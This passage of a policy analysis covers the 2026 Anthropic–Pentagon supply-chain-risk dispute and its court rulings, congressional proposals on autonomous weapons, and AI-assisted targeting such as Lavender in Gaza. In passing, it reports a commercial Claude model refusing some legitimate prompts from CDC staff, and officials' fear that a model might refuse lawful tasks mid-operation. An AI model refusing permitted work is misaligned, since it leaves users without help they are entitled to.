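Amodei answered in public on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted that he would never let the company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars" (capitals removed). He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help.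 A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, and that the decision was final.

The formal documents followed the announcement. On Monday 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum explaining why Anthropic was a risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determinations. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a post on the law firm Wiley's website, records that Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each dated the day before. The letters were based on separate statutes, and according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company did not receive the determination itself under one of them until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.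 Accounts of the dispute can therefore date the designation to 27 February, when it was announced, 3 March, when it was signed, or 4 March, when the letters arrived.

The negotiations were still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each penalty could do

A company that cannot agree with a customer ordinarily loses the contract, and no judge has questioned the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, so most of the pressure came from the other penalties.

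The President's order also affected civilian agencies. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". When Wiley's post appeared, the government had issued no general instructions for carrying out the order, and officials across the government had acted on the President's social media post.

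Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic went further. A company that built radios for the army and used Claude in its own customer service would have had to give up either the army work or Claude. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this and asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. They declined to agree to an injunction against the ban. Lin noted that the department could enforce such a ban quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions.

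The formal designations rested on two statutes. Congress passed one of them, now Section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 out of concern that attackers could reach the military through the global trade in information technology. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, commanding forces, or weapons. It gives him no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business. Before using it, he must consult procurement officials and find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which of these measures he considered and why he ruled them out.

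Section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. According to the National Law Review, Hegseth found an "urgent national security interest" requiring immediate action under this law. In a memorandum that Judge Lin dates to 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove all Anthropic products. The officer also barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

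The exclusion applies to contractors through a standard clause that forbids them to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether the clause covers, for example, an accounting program that runs on Claude and serves a whole company, including the employees who do its Pentagon work. The *National Law Review* expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether to avoid this uncertainty. The exclusion may therefore have some of the same effects as Hegseth's ban, even though it is formally narrower.

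Because of the statutes, the dispute also went to two courts. A company that receives an exclusion notice under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed that petition on 9 March and sued in California the same day over the Section 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February.

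### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the penalties challenged in her court with a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. A further hearing took place on 30 July (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*), and on 27 August Judge Lin gave final judgment without a trial, mostly for Anthropic.

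Judge Lin first found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the penalties, and the government then had to show that it would have imposed them anyway. Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in a memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused silently. Judge Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while officials praised the company and cleared it for secret work. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism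 of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The company had also received no notice or chance to respond before the penalties took effect, though the Fifth Amendment requires both unless the matter is urgent. A response could have changed the analysis, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. To change anything, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon tests and approves before using. In court, the government dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

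Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly states its terms and refuses to change them. She saw no reason to think that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Hegseth had also skipped safeguards that Congress and the department had created. His letters to the committees did not discuss less intrusive measures. The rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael provided it while he was negotiating with the company.

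This last defect directly affects democratic accountability. Congress had allowed the secretary to skip the usual procedures for barring a contractor but required him, in exchange, to give legislators his reasons. The six letters Congress received were identical and did not include those reasons.

Judge Lin did not rule for Anthropic on every point. She rejected its claim that the President lacked the constitutional power to order agencies to stop using a product, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority. She also did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

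### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more cautious from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk" of financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) names the judges as Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao.

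On 25 September the same panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Judge Katsas writing for the majority. According to the *National Law Review*, the case depended on how the 2018 Act defines a supply chain risk. The definition covers the danger that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated its product, in the plain sense of the word, by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the law covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the motive.

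The majority accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, and said that Section 3252 more clearly requires such a motive. It also accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would be enough, reasoning that he could choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of each system that used Claude. Anthropic objected that the designation labeled it a threat to national security, but the judges thought ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging.

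| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law applied | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Main cause of the penalties | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses |
| Chance to respond | Owed beforehand, as nothing was urgent | Enough afterwards, as the government had to act quickly |
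| Milder measures | The secretary did not genuinely consider them | The secretary could reasonably reject them |
| Result | Designation and announcements unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The two courts could both be right about what their differently worded statutes mean, but not about why officials acted in the same few weeks. The majority reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published calls for limits, so the advocacy could not have been the cause. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. She reasoned that officials who were close to a deal with Anthropic could not have feared that it would sabotage its software, and must have wanted to make a public example of it.

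The courts may disagree partly because they reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit had to judge the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own systems, which a contract dispute explains quite well. Such a dispute is a poor explanation for stopping a housing agency from using Claude, or for forbidding contractors to trade with Anthropic on unrelated matters. Only Judge Lin reviewed those measures, and they make her account of the motive more convincing for the announcements of 27 February.

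For now, the government can keep Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but agencies cannot enforce the President's order, and Hegseth's wider ban has no legal force. Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that the government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, was still open in October.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

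Judge Henderson said at the hearing on 19 May, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Her dissent, as the *National Law Review* summarises it, relies on the principle that a catch-all phrase following several specific words normally covers only things of the same kind. For example, a café sign that bans "dogs, cats and other animals" does not apply to human customers, even though humans are animals. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so in her view it means manipulation that is deceptive or intentionally subversive. She warned that on the majority's reading the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

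The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which suggests that it wanted a wider law. That is good evidence about who can pose a risk but weaker evidence about what they must do to pose one, and the text still contains "sabotage" and "maliciously". The *National Law Review* finds the consequences startling. A software company could count as a risk if it can send out updates or cut off customers who do not pay. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the ruling gives the government a similar hold over other AI suppliers.

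On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). They had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The Clearinghouse also listed the case as ongoing in November.

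### The government's best case

The Pentagon has a better argument that does not depend on Michael's mistaken fear of a hidden switch. Officers plan operations around the tools they have. If a tool's maker can rule out a lawful task, officers may discover at a critical moment that they can't use the tool for it, and no one in the chain of command can fix that.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody suspected malice, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A military unit under fire could not wait for a fix, as a public health agency usually can. The Pentagon tests each model beforehand with prompts that imitate its intended uses, which should catch the obvious refusals but cannot cover every situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk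 Label* reports that Judge Katsas said in May, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable." Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

Michael also objected to an offer Anthropic made on 4 December 2025. According to him, its leaders said the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which he described as demanding an "approval role" in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power beyond its usage policy, and the offer would have loosened that policy. Even so, an officer waiting for the company to answer the phone would feel that it had some say. The practical danger was smaller than it sounds, because the limits were contractual. An officer who went ahead without calling would have broken an agreement, but the policy would not have stopped the model from working.

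All this is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for treating Anthropic as a special danger, since the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's lawyers argued that canceling the Pentagon's own contract might not remove Claude from its systems, because other companies build the model into products they sell to the department. Judge Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules seem to deal with risky subcontractors too, and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to leave the choice to the secretary.

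The strongest argument therefore supports removing Claude from military systems, including where it is built into another company's product. It does not support Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which the government stopped defending.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Axios reports that other model-makers also accepted the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press later published, though he was writing about a rival on the day it took the business Anthropic was losing.

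Such a layer might do more than Anthropic's policy did, if it could stop the model from carrying out a forbidden task. But a limit built into the product is also closer to what the D.C. Circuit called manipulation. A supplier can't enforce limits that exist only in a contract, and training them into the model gives the government grounds to exclude the supplier. The supplier is safe only if the government agrees to the limits, and the government can refuse to agree unless the supplier accepts every lawful use.

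An "all lawful uses" clause forbids only what the law already forbids. It does not address Amodei's worry about surveillance, because he thought the law had fallen behind the technology. A supplier that wants more protection has to decide whether to forbid intended surveillance or actual surveillance.

Suppose an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign suspect through large commercial collections of phone locations and purchases. The model follows every connection it finds, and by evening it has assembled detailed profiles of 4,000 Americans who happened to stay in the same hotels as the suspect. The analyst has probably complied with a contract that forbids only intentional surveillance of Americans, because she was looking for someone else, but she has broken one that forbids such surveillance regardless of intent. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more than the user intended, as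 in this case, and a ban on intentional surveillance would not address that.

The two kinds of ban also need different evidence. Proving what an analyst intended means finding out what she was thinking, or at least what her instructions were. An auditor could establish the effect by counting the Americans in the output. But foreign intelligence often contains information about Americans, and a contract that banned effects and allowed none of this information would stop a lot of lawful work. The parties would have to agree on how many people, and how much information about each, make surveillance "mass".

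Either ban depends on someone being able to check compliance, and a supplier can do little checking once its model is running on a classified network. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and the customer kept the risk scores that Anthropic's monitor recorded. The company could ask questions, but doing so proved risky. An Anthropic executive once asked another contractor about how the military had used Claude in an operation. The record does not show exactly what the executive asked, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

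The Pentagon, by contrast, can test a supplier's model freely before deploying it. It can check whether the supplier has kept to their agreement, but the supplier has to trust the Pentagon's account of whether it has done the same. Another company would have the same problem unless its contract gave it more access than Anthropic had, or let an independent inspector with the necessary clearance examine the logs. The public has less information than either the Pentagon or its suppliers, and knows about the dispute over Claude chiefly because Anthropic refused in public and then went to court.

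### The price of refusing

By the autumn, Anthropic had lost less by refusing than it had feared. The company had warned that the penalties could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. Before the March injunction, one partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had since risen above $900 billion. The government was also soon eager to work with the company again. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was promoting for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

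These figures do not show that such penalties are harmless because, as Judge Lin observed, Anthropic's good results came after she had suspended the broadest penalties. A smaller supplier might not have survived until the injunction, and it would have had less to offer the government afterwards. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

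Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, money for lawyers and a court willing to act within weeks, but these gave it no power over its competitors. Seven weeks before the break, Hegseth had made "any lawful use" the rule for all the department's AI contracts, and companies that wanted the work agreed to it. The two limits still apply to customers who accept Anthropic's policy, but the Pentagon can buy models from suppliers that have agreed not to impose them.

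## Who should set the limits on American military AI

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the law to set the limits on its model, and no American statute requires a person to approve an autonomous weapon's attacks. The main rule is the Department of Defense's own policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The executive branch can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

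### The Pentagon's own rule

The Pentagon's current guidance on autonomous weapons took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

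The directive leaves open what "appropriate" means. An officer who approves each target exercises judgment, but so does a commander who decides on Monday that a weapon may search for and attack tanks in an empty valley until Friday. The directive does not require an officer to approve each target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept the commander's broader approval if the commander really understood the weapon.

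Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities, told reporters in January 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive adds a procedure under which senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before development begins and again before forces receive it. The 2023 revision created a working group to help with these reviews and spelled out the steps, which the Arms Control Association took as an attempt to make approval easier. Some defensive weapons are exempt from the review, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a ship. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need. Everyone who writes the rule, applies it or grants an exception works for the executive branch.

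The definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves out programs that propose targets to an officer, even if the officer approves them as fast as they appear. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the definitions need an update, though not a complete rewrite.

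### What the executive has changed

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct it. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties. But the memorandum does not require human judgment over the use of force, and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

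The deadline was 3 September, and no new version had been made public by early December. The Pentagon may still have issued one without announcing it, as it did in April when it approved new principles for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, based on Bloomberg News reporting, quotes a new chapter that predicts a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would take people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

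A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply and the chapter can both be true, since the official described present practice and the chapter describes the future. The public could not compare them before Bloomberg obtained the document, because the latest public version dated from 2018.

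The Pentagon also follows its own policies unevenly. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. It asked about the six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 department memo. Most of the officials had at least begun to apply the principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

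Ten of more than 300 projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The director of the review also pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 has more force within the Pentagon than a memo, but the department still checks its own compliance.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has addressed exceptions to the directive but not yet the directive itself. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets military policy, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive. Legislators can then ask why an official skipped the review, but the waiver stays in force. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive so that fewer weapons needed a review, it would have fewer waivers to report.

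The proposals for the 2027 act go further. On 4 June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). It would require the secretary to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill defines this as the ability to understand the weapon's context, supervise and stop the weapon, and keep its use within the law.

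Kelly's bill covers four of the five conditions for real authority, at least in part. Operators would receive information about the weapon's status and the logic of its decisions. They would be trained for the task and regularly tested on whether they could still identify targets by hand. They would have some means of stopping an attack and could report doubts about a weapon "without fear of reprisal", although the bill does not protect an operator who refuses to use it. The bill does not address the fifth condition, time, so an officer with full information and a working stop button could have only four seconds to use them.

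The exceptions could also undo much of the rule. The design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duty to provide a way to stop the weapon applies "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that a missile meant to fly without a radio link does not need a stop button. Another clause protects weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

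The bill's certification rule is stricter. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, the director of operational test and evaluation, would have to certify any weapon able to select and engage targets without human supervision before forces could receive it. Testers would first try to jam and deceive the weapon, and would test it again after any significant software update. The bill has no waiver for urgent need.

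In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the 2027 act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows a bill that Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats, introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft combines the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility". It would also write the senior review into law and create a register of failures and near misses.

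The draft essentially bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also stop the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills, and noted that it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

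| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | Exceptions and gaps | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Pentagon | Waivers for urgent need; some defensive weapons skip senior review | In force; no updated version known |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Reports to Congress on waivers | The Pentagon | Leaves the waiver power intact | Law |
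| Kelly's bill | "Ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | The secretary and the chief weapons tester | Supervised interception; duties that depend on "system design" | Committee adopted a related amendment |
| Senate committee draft | Both standards above, with limits on domestic surveillance | The Pentagon | No general ban on autonomous weapons | Not passed; expires on 3 January 2027 |

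O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly's amendment would effectively override a revised directive. A statute does outrank a directive, but the Pentagon would still be the first to decide what "appropriate" means. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that without ways to hold people accountable, the provision might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

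Two other bills take different approaches. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would make individuals accountable for each system. It also covers AI that prioritises or recommends targets, which would close part of the gap CSIS describes. In the House, Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", which would leave the Pentagon as much discretion as the directive does.

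None of these proposals was law when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The House had passed its version of the defence act by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A Senate motion to take up the committee's bill had failed to get enough votes on 14 July, 50 to 46. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in November. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine as expecting Congress to settle the act and military spending "at the same time".

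If Congress does not finish the bills by 3 January, they expire and the new Congress starts again. Reed, who co-wrote the human judgment rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee and would then oversee the new draft. Democrats and their allies would still need more votes to override a presidential veto. By 12 November they had at least 255 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, but an override takes 290 and 67 if everyone votes.

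### The government's claim

The government's case against limits set by suppliers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People whom voters can dismiss should decide how the military uses force.
2. The President and the officials he appoints meet that test, and a company's managers do not.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision for itself.
4. So suppliers should not limit lawful uses.

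The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the President, takes this side, as Hegseth and Trump did during the dispute with Anthropic. Trump's June memorandum refers to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability, from our democratic process". It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency may make an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the President's advisers. The memorandum doesn't require a report to Congress.

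Even Amodei concedes that military decisions belong to the department. He can accept the first two premises and still refuse to supply a model if refusing a customer is different from making the customer's decisions.

Suppose the army wants to send 200 small drones over a foreign town for six hours to find and kill fighters who match a description. One officer will watch the drones on a map and can call off any attack. Senior officials have approved the drones, military lawyers have found the plan lawful, and no statute forbids it. In polls, 70% of voters object to it.

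The government's argument would allow the drones to fly. Its defenders can say that voters elect officials to make judgments, and that few people answering a poll have seen the intelligence. That is a fair description of representative government, but it depends on voters being able to find out what officials did and vote them out for it. Voters who would object to the drones may never hear of them. If they do, they can't vote against Trump, because the Constitution bars him from a third term. The same people remained in charge of Directive 3000.09 after the 2026 elections changed who runs Congress.

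So the second premise is weakest for a use that is both unpopular and secret. Even where it holds, it justifies letting accountable officials decide, but it doesn't follow that a company must sell them the tools to carry out their decision.

### The supplier's claim

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is among those who defend a supplier's freedom to refuse. If a company will not sell software for the drones, the army can still buy it elsewhere, write its own or send soldiers, so the third premise is false in an ordinary market. It is closer to true if only two or three companies make a good enough model and all of them refuse, because the army then has no lawful way to do what its commanders decided.

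Suppliers are also partly responsible for what their systems do. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions affect outcomes more as systems become more autonomous. An engineer who knows that a drone confuses shovels with rifles would be wrong to sell it for use over a town without telling the customer.

To say that a supplier's built-in limits are a useful second check is a stronger claim than to say that the supplier has a right to decline. If the company refuses to let its model guide the drones, the majority gets what it wants. But if the poll had shown 70% in favor of using the drones, because soldiers would otherwise have to fight from house to house, the company would still refuse, and the majority could not dismiss its managers. The limit depends on the company's judgment, which may be better or worse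 than the public's.

A supplier's refusal is more useful for alerting legislators than for restricting the military. Anthropic's public refusal did not impose its two limits on the military, but it gave legislators a reason to consider them. Four months later, the Senate committee's draft was its first attempt to regulate these uses, and Bloomberg Law linked the draft to Anthropic's concerns. That is a good reason to let a supplier decline without any penalty beyond losing the contract.

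### The case for Congress

Others want Congress to set the limits by law, rather than leave the last word to Anthropic or Hegseth. They include the security writer Bruce Schneier, his co-author Nathan Sanders, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress in October, Allison McManus urged Congress to put such rules into the 2027 act.

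This position accepts the government's first premise but uses it to argue against the second. Voters can vote out members of Congress too, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Legislators from both parties have to debate a statute in public, and a new secretary cannot revoke it alone. Congress can also forbid one use of a weapon and allow another, whereas a voter who dislikes the drones can only vote for or against a candidate.

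The town is a hard case for this position because Congress has said nothing about it. The government treats such silence as permission. That would be reasonable if Congress had debated the drones and chosen to allow them, but the human judgment rules in the 2027 act seem to have stalled for other reasons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules. According to War on the Rocks, a magazine on national security, Senate Democrats blocked the whole bill in protest at the war with Iran. Kelly himself had voted against it in committee because of its cost and the war. The rules' failure to pass is therefore poor evidence that legislators approve of weapons not bound by them.

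The proposed statute might not stop the drones. The officer at the map can supervise them and call off an attack, which is most of what Kelly's bill would require, but if each drone finds one possible target an hour, she has 18 seconds for each target. To follow the 70%, Congress would have to write a more exact rule, such as a ban on attacking people in towns unless an officer has approved each target.

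Until Congress acts, the executive decides what the army does and each supplier decides what it sells, so the majority has no reliable way to prevail in this case. Congress is the best place to correct the rule because it can settle the matter for every supplier at once, and voters can replace its members if they dislike the result.

### If the executive denies that it is bound

An act of Congress may not change what the Pentagon does. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has responded to recent statutes arising from the 2026 defence act by refusing to follow them or denying that Congress can limit its power. The article concludes that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements against a disobedient executive, so it must instead use funding, oversight and even impeachment.

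Plans for a new drone command show a milder form of the problem. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) explains in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that such a command needs authority from Congress. By early December its support in the 2027 act looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The two men leading the project wrote on 30 November that if Congress did not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegating powers he already has may be lawful, but the officials had planned how to go ahead without the legislation they were seeking.

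War on the Rocks is too pessimistic about the courts, since Judge Lin enforced a statute against Hegseth. But she could do so because Anthropic had suffered a loss and had the money to sue. A rule on human judgment would mainly protect people in foreign towns, who are far less likely to get a case into an American court. If the Pentagon ignored such a rule, there might be nobody able to sue.

Limits set through funding depend less on finding someone who can sue. Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon that lacks the tester's certificate. The President can veto a bill with that condition, but he would then lose the rest of the money in it. From January, Democratic-led committees will write these bills. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials, which would help Congress learn of a breach.

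The certificate would also mean little if the testing office had too few people to do the tests. In this year's budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

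## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The rules before Congress mostly concern weapons that pick their own targets. In the wars in Gaza and Iran, armies used software at an earlier stage, to help decide whom or what to bomb, and officers then approved the strikes. Both armies could say they kept a person in the loop, but it is less clear how much power that person had over the decision.

### From data to strike

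The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from detecting a target to checking the result of an attack. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, lists the people who have traditionally worked on it in the American military: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Software can now do some of the work at every step.

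| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Combine satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals | Choose what to watch, and record what each site is used for |
| Nomination | Mark a person or place as a possible target and rank it | Set the aims of the campaign, and accept or drop suggestions |
| Verification | Flag old or contradictory records, if someone has built it to do so | Compare the nomination with independent evidence |
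| Legal and civilian-harm assessment | Draft a legal justification | Judge whether the attack is lawful and who else it might hurt |
| Approval | Present options | Authorise or refuse the strike |
| Attack | Recommend a weapon | Launch it |

A mistake during collection carries through the chain unless someone catches it during verification. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries link several algorithms together, so the flaws of one feed into the next. If three linked programs are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in only 73% of cases. An officer who sees only the last output can't tell which cases those are.

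### Lavender in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, a program the Israeli army used after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers. They had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call published their accounts in *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) on 3 April 2024.

Lavender was designed to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. According to +972 Magazine, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers had general permission to adopt its lists without checking why the program had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes the passage in which one officer called the staff a "rubber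 stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man.

Two other programs reportedly worked alongside Lavender. According to The Conversation, Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a person marked by Lavender had come home, often to his family. If Lavender was wrong about a man, a strike on his home could also kill relatives who had never been on any list.

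Press coverage also gives Lavender a 10% error rate, which appears in Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the whole list would be wrongly marked. The figure is weak evidence without an account of how it was calculated, because an error rate depends on whom the army counts as a militant. For example, marking someone who does office work for Hamas might be correct under one definition and a mistake under another.

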